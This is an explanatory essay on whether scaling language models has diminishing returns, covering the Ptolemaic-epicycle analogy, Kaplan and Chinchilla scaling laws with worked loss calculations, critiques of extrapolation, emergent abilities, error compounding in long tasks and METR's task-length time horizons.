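Vardanian is more interested in the technology than in theories of language. He starts from a mathematical similarity between a sum of circles and a neural network. Each circle brings a radius, a speed and a starting angle to adjust. A layer of a network computes

h = σ(Wx + b)

where x is the input, W and b are adjustable parameters, and σ is a fixed function that bends the result so that it is no longer a straight line. Developers stack many such layers. In both cases, more pieces allow a closer match.

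Vardanian expects something more compact to replace today's models, which is a cautious form of the claim that the field is on the wrong path. He says there is no clear way to know whether it is. He would also bet that two parts of present-day AI, memory and optimisation, will survive any revolution. Optimisation includes the method that adjusts a network's parameters during training. If he is right, much of the work on language models would carry over.

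Still Water's blog essay *Ptolemaic Thinking in the Age of AI* likens the complexity of neural networks to planetary models with as many as 80 epicycles. Its author learned from a lecture by Gingerich that Copernicus's achievement was a simpler system, not a better fit. But the figure of 80 epicycles comes from the story that Gingerich spent years disproving. The essay also says that all transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, are "overfitted to their data" compared with scientists' models. A large number of parameters can't show that a model is overfitted, because overfitting means doing badly on new data.

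Chomsky argued against statistical learning in general on the grounds that a child can't learn the values of 10⁹ parameters in a childhood of 10⁸ seconds. Piantadosi replies that the parameters aren't learned one at a time, because a single sentence can shift millions of them together. He adds that the human brain has about 80 billion neurons, each with thousands of connections, and a child has the same amount of time to adjust those. If a huge number of adjustable parts were enough to make a system Ptolemaic, the brain would be more Ptolemaic than any language model.

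### Prediction without compression

Neuroscientists face the same question about the brain. *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine *The Transmitter*, begins with Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's theory of the electrical spike of a nerve cell. Their equations, which have four variables, predict the shape of the spike and explain its cause, a fast flow of sodium into the cell followed by a slower flow of potassium out. Laboratories now train large networks on recordings of brain activity instead. These networks may predict the recordings well, but researchers then need a second model to find out what the first has learned.

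The essay calls the danger "prediction without compression". It describes a theory as a short description of a much larger body of observations, which people can understand because it is small enough to run through in their heads. It adds that a compact principle can be applied to new problems. The main evidence is an experiment by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, whose network predicted simulated orbits accurately without arriving at one unified law of gravity.

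Piantadosi's chapter contains a partial answer, though he was not writing about neuroscience. In information theory, the loss also measures how many bits it takes to record the text with the model's help. Training a model to lower its loss therefore means training it to describe the text in fewer bits, so language models do compress. But recovering the text also requires the model, and GPT-3 has more than one parameter for every two tokens of its training text. Newton's law fits on one line, whereas the networks compress their data without giving people anything short enough to think with.

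Two other points in the essay are weaker. It says that accuracy barely improved when Newton replaced the epicycles, but Kepler had replaced them earlier, and accuracy improved greatly. It also calls the transformer less principled than Ptolemy, who "at least had a prior", the assumption that the heavens move in circles. Kodner and colleagues, who do not defend language models, insist that neural networks have strong biases too, even if nobody understands those biases well. Futrell and Mahowald describe one of them as a preference for simple functions. This preference might help a network more than the assumption of circles helped Ptolemy.

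### When the patches are the epicycles

Krishnan uses the patch version of the comparison, complaining that developers keep adding epicycles to get closer to exceptional performance "instead of changing the core generator", meaning the underlying rule. His example is self-driving cars. People learn to drive in about 50 hours, but by 2019 Waymo had driven 20 million real miles and 10 billion simulated ones, and its engineers were still correcting unusual cases one by one.

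He thinks this happens because training can settle on a wrong rule that fits the data. In support, he cites E. Mark Gold's 1967 theorem that no method can guarantee a learner will ever settle on the right rule if it sees only correct examples and the set of possible rules is rich enough.

Piantadosi cites a later result by Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi that seems to point the other way. They showed that an ideal learner can recover the correct rules from correct examples alone, even when any computable language is possible. Kodner and colleagues object that this learner has to do calculations no computer can do, and that the proof restricts how the examples are produced. Neither theorem shows what a real network will learn from real text. A learner can still succeed even though Gold's theorem rules out a guarantee that it will.

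Krishnan concedes that next-token prediction worked so well because it often did learn the right thing. He accepts that, with enough data, models learn the underlying principles of some subjects, though not reliably. Reasoning helps them further, because a model that tries an answer and finds that it fails gets the kind of negative example that Gold's learner lacks. He writes that, for most purposes, what the models do is reasoning. But he worries that they also learned from examples how to reason, so the same problem applies to their reasoning.

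He also allows that more scale might solve the problem, but adds that "at some point scale is probably not enough". This is a mild version of the ceiling claim. He expects machines that can do any job people do now but can't yet adapt to every new job people might think up.

Several readers objected to the comparison in the comments on Krishnan's newsletter, Strange Loop Canon. One pointed out that people believed in epicycles for most of the time it took to discover gravity. This reader argued that a model that comes up with epicycles is making the same mistake as some very capable astronomers, so it would be strange to conclude from the mistake that the model can't reason. Krishnan replied that he had never said it couldn't. Another reader suggested treating epicycles as a lower grade of understanding and Newton's law as a higher one, with language models moving upwards, and Krishnan agreed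 that this was what he meant. A third questioned whether most phenomena have a generator at all, and Krishnan answered that enough of them do.

One reader argued that if developers keep adding new kinds of memory, learning and causal reasoning until the model finds the right rules, the result may no longer be a language model. The reader compared this to riding a bicycle to the moon after removing the wheels and adding rocket engines. This is a problem for anyone who uses the patch version of the argument to predict failure, because a long enough series of patches can amount to a new design. The critic and the developer may then disagree only about what to call it.

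### Epicycles as a strength

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) first applies the comparison to how people test AI. Whenever models gain a new ability, such as using tools or writing code, researchers introduce a new benchmark for it. Krakauer calls each benchmark an "epicycle of evaluation", and the list grows without anyone finding a law behind it. In his version, Kepler's step would be to find a few underlying abilities that account for all the scores. Newton's would be to find a law for how those abilities change from one generation of models to the next.

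Krakauer looked for such abilities in the published scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks. A single common factor accounted for 92 per cent of the variation on five of the benchmarks among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77 per cent among seven released between April and September 2024. He thinks models were becoming more specialised as developers tried different designs and added tools. The samples are very small, and his statistical tests could not confirm a second factor.

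He then argues that if the models themselves are gaining specialised abilities one after another, they are becoming more Ptolemaic and more capable at the same time. He concludes that epicycles are "not necessarily deleterious given enough computational power", since a computer can handle many more circles than a human astronomer could. He suggests that intelligent systems might keep becoming more complicated and more able, "albeit less attractive".

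Krakauer says that testing a language model without its tools is like testing a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write. This answers people who see tools as patches. Writing and mathematics did not change the human brain much, and few people would call them epicycles. But his argument does not address the claim about explanation, since a system can work very well and still be too complicated for anyone to understand.

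### What the comparison can prove

Ptolemy's astronomical tables were useful for more than a thousand years, although they did not contain the cause of the planets' motion. Accurate prediction alone therefore does not prove that a system has found the mechanism behind what it predicts. Anyone who argues that a language model must understand English because it predicts English so well has to answer this objection.

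The counterexample can't show that any particular model lacks the mechanism. To find that out, researchers have to look inside the model or test it on cases where the right and wrong rules give different answers. Futrell and Mahowald describe a test of this kind by Ahuja and colleagues, who trained models on English-like text in which the subject always stood next to its verb. The models still preferred "The key to the cabinets is on the table" to the same sentence with "are", so they were not simply matching the verb to the nearest noun. They could still have been matching it to the first noun, which also gives "is" here, and testing for that requires other sentences.

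Critics also chose epicycles knowing that astronomers eventually abandoned them. Kepler fitted curves to Tycho's observations, and his third law was a numerical pattern with no known cause until Newton explained it. Someone who chose Kepler instead of Ptolemy could use the history of astronomy to argue that fitting data leads to laws.

The claims about the future of AI need evidence that astronomy can't provide. The stalling claim is about how much the next improvement will cost, and Ptolemy's story offers no evidence about that. The ceiling claim requires evidence that important human work depends on mechanisms the models can't learn. The most convincing evidence for the wrong-path claim would be a more compact system that does what language models do, just as Kepler's ellipses described the planets' motions more compactly than epicycles. Futrell and Mahowald observe that formal linguists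 have not yet produced a system that can learn and use language as well as language models do in practice.

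## Scaling laws and diminishing returns in prediction error

Researchers have trained hundreds of language models of different sizes and fitted curves to the results to estimate how much more compute it would take to reduce the loss further.

### Kaplan and Chinchilla

Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models at OpenAI, varying the number of parameters, the amount of text and the training compute. The loss followed a power law in each of the three. Multiplying any one of them by a fixed factor therefore divided the loss by a fixed factor, which gives a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The exponent for compute was about 0.05, so ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 11 per cent. The depth and width of the network made little difference.

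Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any additional compute to make their models larger. With ten times the compute, a developer would use 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the text. Developers followed this advice for two years. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters, 60 per cent more than GPT-3, but was trained on about the same amount of text, 300 billion tokens.

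At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion as compute increases. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as had been used for Gopher, a model four times its size. Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher on a wide range of tests and needed less compute to run.

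Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that the rule only minimizes loss for a fixed training budget. Many developers now train small models on far more text than the rule suggests, because small models cost less to run.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan's team to the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment in training and which developers lower during a run. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made training on less text look worse than it was. Pearce and Song, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attributed much of the difference to how parameters were counted. Kaplan's team had left out the parameters that turn tokens into lists of numbers, which are a large share of the total in small models. Porian,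 Wortsman and colleagues, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result and then eliminated the disagreement by correcting three other details of the set-up. They found that the learning-rate schedule was not essential. The dispute was about how to divide the compute, and nobody in it doubted that the loss falls smoothly as compute grows.

### The formula and a worked example

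Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in one formula, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, however well the model is trained. The third is the extra loss from stopping training after D tokens. Together, the second and third terms make up the reducible loss. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay by a practitioner, likens them to the aperture and exposure time of a telescope.

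The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For a model of Chinchilla's size they give

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

Now multiply both the parameters and the tokens by ten. Training compute grows with the product of the two, so it rises a hundredfold, and the loss becomes

L = 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81.

The total loss has fallen by about 6 per cent, and the reducible part has halved. At a loss of 1.94, the model's average uncertainty about the next token is the same as if it were choosing among 6.9 equally likely tokens. At 1.81 the number is 6.1, and at the floor of 1.69 it would be 5.4.

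*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) revised these constants. It recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a published graph, and fitted the same formula to them, which gave E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. Hoffmann's team had averaged the fitting errors when it should have added them up, which made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped too early. Rounding added to the error, because writing 0.28 for an exponent of 0.2849 overstates the data term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens.

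The two sets of constants give similar losses for Chinchilla but diverge as models grow:

| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, original constants (reducible part) | Loss, re-estimated constants (reducible part) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 (0.247) | 1.974 (0.157) |
| 100 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.814 (0.124) | 1.886 (0.069) |
| 10,000 | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1.752 (0.062) | 1.848 (0.030) |
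| 1,000,000 | 70 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 1.722 (0.032) | 1.831 (0.013) |

With the new constants, the first hundredfold increase removes 56 per cent of the reducible loss but only 4 per cent of the total. The original constants predict a loss of 1.814 for the second model, slightly below the new floor of 1.817, which no model could beat if the new constants are right. The standard error on the new floor is 0.03, much larger than the gap between the two figures, so the data do not show whether a loss of 1.814 is possible.

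### Pitfalls of fitting and extrapolating

Researchers can't measure E directly, so they infer it from how the curve bends, and small errors in the fit can change the estimate substantially. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, a blog post by a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, calls scaling laws one of the most critical empirical findings in deep learning, but devotes a section to how hard they are to fit. DeepTech's *翁荔最新博文深度拆解Scaling Laws* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the post, explains that the fitted exponents depend on how precisely the losses were recorded, the settings of the fitting program, the range of model sizes included and what counts as a parameter. Weng added a simulation in which readers can change the noise or the range and see how the forecast for a large model drifts.

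Extrapolation makes this worse because developers use small runs to plan very large ones. A slight error in an exponent has little visible effect within the range of the experiments, but the effect compounds with each further tenfold increase in scale. The original Chinchilla constants, for example, imply that a model of Chinchilla's size should get about 70 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann's other two methods suggested 20, which is the ratio the team used and the one the re-estimate also gives. The published margins of error were too narrow to reveal the problem. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, whereas Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500.

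The form of the law is also an assumption. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight curve in their supposedly straight line, so projections from the smallest models differed from those from larger ones. They left this for later work. Li and colleagues, in *(Mis)Fitting Scaling Laws*, surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling. Of these, 45 fitted a power law, and most did not report enough detail to reproduce the result. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* draws on 485 published models and finds that predictions are substantially more accurate when they use measurements from the middle of training runs as well as the final losses.

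These uncertainties weaken long-range forecasts by both critics and enthusiasts of scaling. The fitted floor on prediction error doesn't show that models have nearly run out of room to improve, and the trend may not hold over another millionfold increase in scale. The broad pattern, that each gain requires a multiple of the resources used for the last, is much better established than any of the constants.

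### Two readings of one curve

Both sides accept the pattern, but Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* uses Kaplan's graphs to argue against the idea that language models scale well. The straight lines look like steady progress, but the scale is logarithmic, so each step along the axis takes ten times as much compute as the one before. The essay argues that better algorithms don't change this. If they cut the compute needed by a factor of three in a year, the whole curve shifts, but each further step still takes ten times as much compute. A computer scientist whose method takes exponential time would not call it great progress to keep making the method three times faster.

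If a developer divides compute optimally between parameters and tokens, the reducible loss falls as compute to the power −ab/(a + b), where ab/(a + b) is 0.154 with the original constants and 0.178 with the new ones. Halving the reducible loss therefore takes about 90 times the compute by the first estimate and about 50 times by the second. The compute required grows steeply, roughly as the sixth power of the factor by which the loss falls. This is a power law, and the growth is exponential only if every halving counts as an equal step in quality.

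Lu (2026) defends the laws in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* while accepting that returns diminish. Lu finds it surprising that progress has stayed economically worthwhile anyway. Lu's explanation is that "compute" in the formula means an abstract amount of work, regardless of how efficiently chips and software do it. The electricity and hardware that developers pay for can therefore get cheaper per unit of work without changing the curve. If algorithms alone cut the required compute by a factor of three every year, which is Forethought's figure, a developer with a constant budget would gain a factor of 50 to 90 in effective compute in about four years, enough to halve the reducible loss.

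The 6 per cent fall is an improvement of 0.123 per token, which adds up to 123 over a thousand tokens. The larger model therefore gives a typical passage of that length about 10⁵³ times the probability that the smaller model gives it. The 6 per cent figure and the 10⁵³ figure are equally valid, since both follow from the same two losses, but neither measures what a model can do with its predictions.

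### Coveney and Succi's wall

Coveney and Succi, who specialise in computer simulation, give the most pessimistic reading of the scaling exponents. In *The wall confronting large language models* (2025), they argue that scaling can't make language models reliable enough for science with any reasonable amount of resources.

Coveney and Succi start from simulation methods whose errors scientists already understand. The Monte Carlo method estimates a quantity from many random samples, and its error falls as the inverse square root of their number. Ten times the accuracy takes 10² = 100 times the samples, which scientists consider computationally demanding. Coveney and Succi treat a language model's loss as the same kind of error. If the error falls as the resource to the power −α, cutting it tenfold takes 10^(1/α) times as much of the resource. Kaplan's values of α were about 0.075 for parameters,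 0.095 for data and 0.05 for compute. Coveney and Succi round up to 0.1, which favours the models and gives a factor of ten billion. Kaplan's exponent for compute gives 10²⁰.

They also suggest why the exponents are so low. A neural network can learn only because it transforms its inputs nonlinearly, which turns a bell curve of values into a different distribution. The new distribution often has fat tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve, and estimating them accurately takes far more data. On this view, the nonlinearity that lets the models learn also makes their errors persist and accumulate. They cite a theorem by Calude and Longo that chance correlations multiply as a dataset grows, whatever the data are about.

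To them, a real wall would be a point beyond which more resources make accuracy worse. They grant that language models have not met one, so the wall in the title is not a point where progress stops. They think the debate about walls matters little, because further gains would take too many resources either way.

The figure of 10²⁰ is unsound because Kaplan's power laws, as Coveney and Succi use them, have no irreducible term. Cutting a loss of 1.94 tenfold would bring it to 0.19, far below any estimate of the irreducible loss, so even a perfect predictor could not do it. A fairer target is to cut only the reducible part tenfold, which takes about three million times the compute with Hoffmann's constants and about 400,000 times with the re-estimate. These increases are still enormous and support the general complaint, but they are thirteen or fourteen orders of magnitude smaller than 10²⁰.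 Coveney and Succi say that DeepMind's later work conveys essentially the same message as Kaplan's, which is true of the diminishing returns but not of their size.

Coveney and Succi also don't connect loss to reliability, because they never calculate how often a model with a given loss will get a fact wrong. They concede that the loss is not an error in the usual scientific sense, and that driving it too low can make a model worse. Much of the loss is uncertainty about phrasing, which doesn't matter to a scientist who wants to know a boiling point. Their analysis also leaves out models trained to reason before answering. *a quick note on ai scaling asymptotes*, a forum discussion, mentions evidence from other kinds of generative model that performance on some tasks kept improving even as the loss approached its floor.

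Their explanation of the low exponents is more of a conjecture than a derivation. Almost any nonlinear function turns a bell curve into some other distribution, and the argument doesn't produce 0.1 or any other value. They acknowledge that the outcome depends heavily on detail, and that the functions used in practical networks help to limit the tails. Their point about chance correlations is hard to reconcile with the measurements. In Hoffmann's runs the model saw most tokens only once, so the training loss was close to the loss on unseen text. If false patterns had been crowding out real ones, that loss should have risen as the data grew, but it kept falling.

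### Why the loss follows a power law

Power laws in machine learning are older than large language models. DeepTech's account of Weng's post cites theoretical work by Amari and colleagues from 1992, and experiments by Hestness and colleagues from 2017 on translation, speech, images and text. In those experiments, the exponent depended mainly on the task. A better network lowered the whole error curve without making it steeper. If that holds in general, a critic's preferred design might reach a given loss with much less compute and still face the same diminishing returns.

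Language models' prediction error falls more slowly with scale than theory had suggested. Hoffmann and colleagues note that for simple two-layer networks the size term should fall as 1/N^(1/2), and that the data term could at best fall as 1/D^(1/2). They measured exponents well below one half for both terms and urged researchers to look for methods that raise them.

Epicycles suggest one possible explanation for such slow progress. When circles are fitted to a square orbit, doubling their number roughly halves the error. This is a power law, and it arises because circles fit corners poorly. The error shrinks much faster for the smooth orbit of Mars. One could conclude that a slow power law arises when a model fits data with unsuitable pieces.

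Eric Michaud and colleagues' quantization model offers a different explanation, which shows why that conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose that predicting text requires a huge number of separate facts and skills, and that the k-th most common one is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+c). A model with room for n of them learns the n most common ones perfectly. The remaining loss comes from the rarer ones, whose frequencies add up to a total proportional to 1/n^c. The loss therefore follows a power law, even though the model has approximated nothing. On a graph, its loss would look the same as that of a model that was merely fitting curves.

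More recent work derives the exponents from the way networks store information. *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu's summary of three papers, begins with superposition, in which a model represents many more features than it has dimensions. A feature might be "this is a legal text" or "the subject is plural", and the network stores it as a direction in a space with m dimensions, where m is the network's width. Only m directions can be at right angles to one another. If the network stores more than m features, some of them overlap, and reading one picks up interference from others. For two random directions in m dimensions, the squared overlap averages 1/m. The loss from this interference is therefore proportional to 1/m, so doubling the width halves it.

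According to Liu, adding layers reduces a model's error by averaging. Successive layers make partly independent corrections to the same prediction, and the squared error of an average of many independent estimates is inversely proportional to their number. A third component of the loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time.

These results imply an exponent for model size close to the measured values of 0.34 and 0.35. The number of parameters, N, grows as the width squared times the depth. If width and depth grow in proportion, N grows as the cube of the width, so a loss inversely proportional to width is proportional to 1/N^(1/3). If the exponent for data is also one third, the exponent for compute is one sixth, and halving the reducible loss takes 2⁶ = 64 times the compute. This figure lies between the two estimates from the fitted formula.

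If Liu is right, diminishing returns come from crowding and averaging, which would affect a network of this kind whether or not the features it stores are the true causes behind the text. The language itself may also set some of the limits. The introductory essay *scaling laws* describes a 2026 paper by Cagnetta, Raventós, Ganguli and Wyart that predicts the data exponent from statistics of the text. These accounts don't all agree on the cause, and no experiment has yet singled one out.

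### When the text runs out

The formula assumes a supply of fresh text, which soon becomes hard to find. The training run in the third row of the table above would require 140 trillion tokens, a hundred times what Chinchilla used, and Chinchilla's training already went through Wikipedia 3.4 times. Compute is growing much faster than the supply of good text.

According to the formula, a larger model gains little if the training text stays at 1.4 trillion tokens. With infinitely many parameters, the second term disappears, but the third stays at 0.163, so the loss never falls below 1.85.

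The obvious remedy is to train on the same text again. DeepTech describes a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues, who found that the value of repeated text decays exponentially, with each pass worth a fixed fraction of the one before, so the total value has a ceiling. If each pass were worth 90 per cent of the previous one, endless repetition would be worth no more than ten times the original text. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a guide for particle physicists, notes that this analysis assumes repetition never does harm. Lovelace and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption and added a penalty for overfitting, which affected larger models more. Weng cautions that both formulas are empirical fits with no theory behind them.

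By November 2026 there was evidence that the penalty depends heavily on how developers train their models. *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026), a report from the company Q Labs, describes experiments that varied the number of parameters and passes over fixed datasets. Earlier studies had kept weight decay constant. Weight decay pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, which discourages elaborate fits to small details. The report found that the best setting rises steeply with both model size and the number of passes. With that setting, training larger models for more passes kept lowering the loss on the same text, whereas doing so with earlier recipes raised it.

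They also averaged the predictions of several models, a method known as ensembling. The cheap version uses copies of one model saved at different points in a single run, so it needs no extra training compute. Their formula has the three terms of Chinchilla's, with the number of tokens now counting repeats, plus two more:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P(R − 1)^δ (N/U^γ)^κ − F(1 − 1/M)^μ / (N^ν U^ε R^ρ)

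Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes over them, and M is the number of models in the ensemble. The fourth term is the overfitting penalty, which is zero when R is 1. The last term is the gain from ensembling, which is zero for one model and approaches a limit as M grows. The remaining letters are fitted constants.

For a dataset of 5 trillion tokens, Chinchilla's rule gives a limit of 250 billion parameters. Under the new law, the total across the whole ensemble is about 7,000 times as large at 10²⁹ operations of training compute, which is why the title mentions a "quadrillion". This is a very long extrapolation, so the pitfalls that Weng describes apply fully. Some of the experiments used only 50 million tokens, a hundred-thousandth as many, and the team tested its training settings at up to 16 times the compute used to fit them.

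The evidence is stronger for the direction of the result than for the number. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang and Miao (2026) independently found that ensembling delays the point where repeated text starts to do harm, and that it can beat a single wider or deeper model for the same amount of training. They attribute this to variance, because models trained on the same text make partly different mistakes and averaging cancels some of them. In their analysis, too, the loss above its limiting value falls as a power of compute.

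The loss can therefore keep falling when text is scarce. But a developer who can't buy more text has to spend the money on more parameters, more passes over the same text, and ensembles of models, all of which also bring diminishing returns.

### What premise 1 establishes about loss

Premise 1, that each further gain takes a multiple of the resources the last one took, is true of prediction error. Halving the reducible loss takes roughly 50 to 90 times as much compute and, on Chinchilla's recipe, 7 to 12 times as much text. Better algorithms and cheaper chips have made each step less expensive, but they haven't removed the multiple.

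The fitted curve has no point at which the gains stop. Each time compute is multiplied by the same factor, the remaining reducible loss falls by the same proportion, so diminishing returns alone don't establish that scaling is stalling. The curve doesn't show whether developers can keep paying for more compute. The slow decline also doesn't show that the models lack the mechanism behind language, since a learner that acquired one exact rule after another could produce the same curve.

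Under the formula, all further scaling beyond Chinchilla can lower the loss by only about 0.16 to 0.25, if the estimates of E are roughly right. The formula doesn't measure how much ability that reduction would add. Loss tracks performance on actual tasks surprisingly well, but *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) calls the relationship "far from absolute".

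## Whether small gains in prediction bring large gains in ability

The scaling formula predicts a model's loss, but the dispute over whether scaling is a dead end is about what models can do. Loss and ability can improve at different rates because loss is an average over every token, while a handful of tokens may decide whether a piece of work succeeds.

In a worked solution of a thousand tokens, the result may depend on five digits. If a larger model raises the probability of each correct digit from 0.1 to 0.9, its chance of getting all five right rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 59 per cent, but its average loss per token falls by only 0.011. Another model could get the same reduction by making every token about 1 per cent more likely, and its answers would hardly improve.

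By 2024, sceptics were already arguing that although the loss falls predictably, no similar law covers new abilities, so past gains in ability did not guarantee more. They also suspected that models can do only the kinds of task that appear in their training text, in which case more text would stop helping once it contained no new kinds. Some thought developers might already be at that limit. Progress since then is evidence against that guess, but it is still impossible to predict a future ability from a loss curve.

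### Sudden abilities and sudden scores

Abilities are hardest to forecast if they appear suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of tasks on which smaller models did little better than guessing, while models above a certain size did far better. They called these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

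Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a test asks for a five-digit sum and gives credit only when every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right with probability p then scores p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score rises from 3 to 17 to 59 per cent. Counting correct digits would show steady progress. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, more than 92 per cent of the apparent jumps occurred under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

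So ability can grow smoothly even when the score jumps. The jump still matters to people who use the model, since a bank can't use a sum with only four of its five digits correct. A smooth measure helps researchers forecast ability only if they can find it beforehand, which is hard for tasks that draw on many skills at once.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, apply the same arithmetic to work that takes many steps. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never repairs a mistake. Its chance of finishing t steps without error is pᵗ. The longest task it can finish with probability s is therefore

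H = ln s / ln p.

| Chance of getting each step right | Steps at even odds of success | Steps at 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising accuracy on single steps from 99 to 99.9 per cent makes the longest feasible task ten times as long, though a test of single steps would show a gain of only 0.9 percentage points. LeCun had used similar assumptions in a 2023 talk to reach the opposite conclusion, on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" (autoregressive models write one token at a time). He stressed that any fixed error rate makes a long enough task fail, whereas Sinha and colleagues stress how quickly the feasible length grows as the error rate falls.

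Even with compounding, each further gain takes more compute. When the success rate per step, p, is close to 1, the task length H is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the errors doubles the length. If errors per step fell only as fast as the reducible loss, each doubling would still take 50 to 90 times the compute, and a tenfold increase in length would take between 400,000 and three million times. A small gain in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of task a model can complete, but whether it justifies the compute depends on how quickly errors actually fall with scale.

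### Models thrown off by their own mistakes

To measure how errors build up, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

The tests covered two families of open models, Qwen3 and Gemma3, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, the chance that the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made no mistakes fell below 50 per cent. With a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn, it would not have fallen that low until turn 69. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, and the benefit of size did not seem to shrink, although at most four sizes per family is too few to establish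 a law. Taking a majority vote among many answers from a small model did not produce the same gain.

Accuracy fell as the task went on, which contradicts the assumption of a constant p. Two possible causes were the length of the record the model had to read and the mistakes in it. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues wrote made-up histories with a chosen share of wrong totals and checked whether the model made the next addition correctly from the total it was given. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat lower than at the start, but models with more than 200 billion parameters showed almost none of this decline. Accuracy dropped further as the share of errors in the history rose, and larger models were no more resistant to this effect. A model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text may add more mistakes to a text that already contains many.

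Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not have this problem. Qwen3's reasoning versions were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier total was wrong as when the earlier totals were right. This may be because their training rewards completing the task rather than predicting likely text, or because their earlier reasoning was removed from the record, so they started each turn afresh. Deleting old turns also helped the ordinary models.

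Reasoning also made a large difference when a model had to add many numbers in a single turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could not reliably add more than six numbers. Among the reasoning models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120 numbers with 80 per cent accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432, and GPT-5 could add 2,176.

Keeping a running total is an odd stand-in for a job, since a calculator does it perfectly, and Sinha and colleagues say that success on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks. Their scoring also gives no credit for correcting mistakes, which is a large part of real work, as when a programmer runs code, sees it fail and fixes it. If a model gets 99 per cent of steps right and corrects nine out of ten mistakes before they do harm, its effective accuracy is 99.9 per cent, and the length of task it can complete half the time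 rises from 69 steps to 693. Better checking can therefore extend the tasks a model can complete as much as better prediction can, without any change in the loss.

### How long a task models can complete

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures the length of tasks by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. The horizon is a measure of difficulty, not of how long the model runs. Models are usually several times faster than people when they succeed.

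METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores the results. Skilled contractors with about five years' experience attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then gets six separate attempts at every task. If P is the probability that the model succeeds at a task that takes people a time t, METR fits the curve

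ln(P/(1 − P)) = α − β log₂ t

by adjusting α and β. The horizon is the value of t at which P is one half, which works out as 2 to the power α/β.

GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. In January 2026, Cotra had forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. METR published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). By then, models such as GPT-6 Astra were completing tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which puts the doubling time at 3.6 months.

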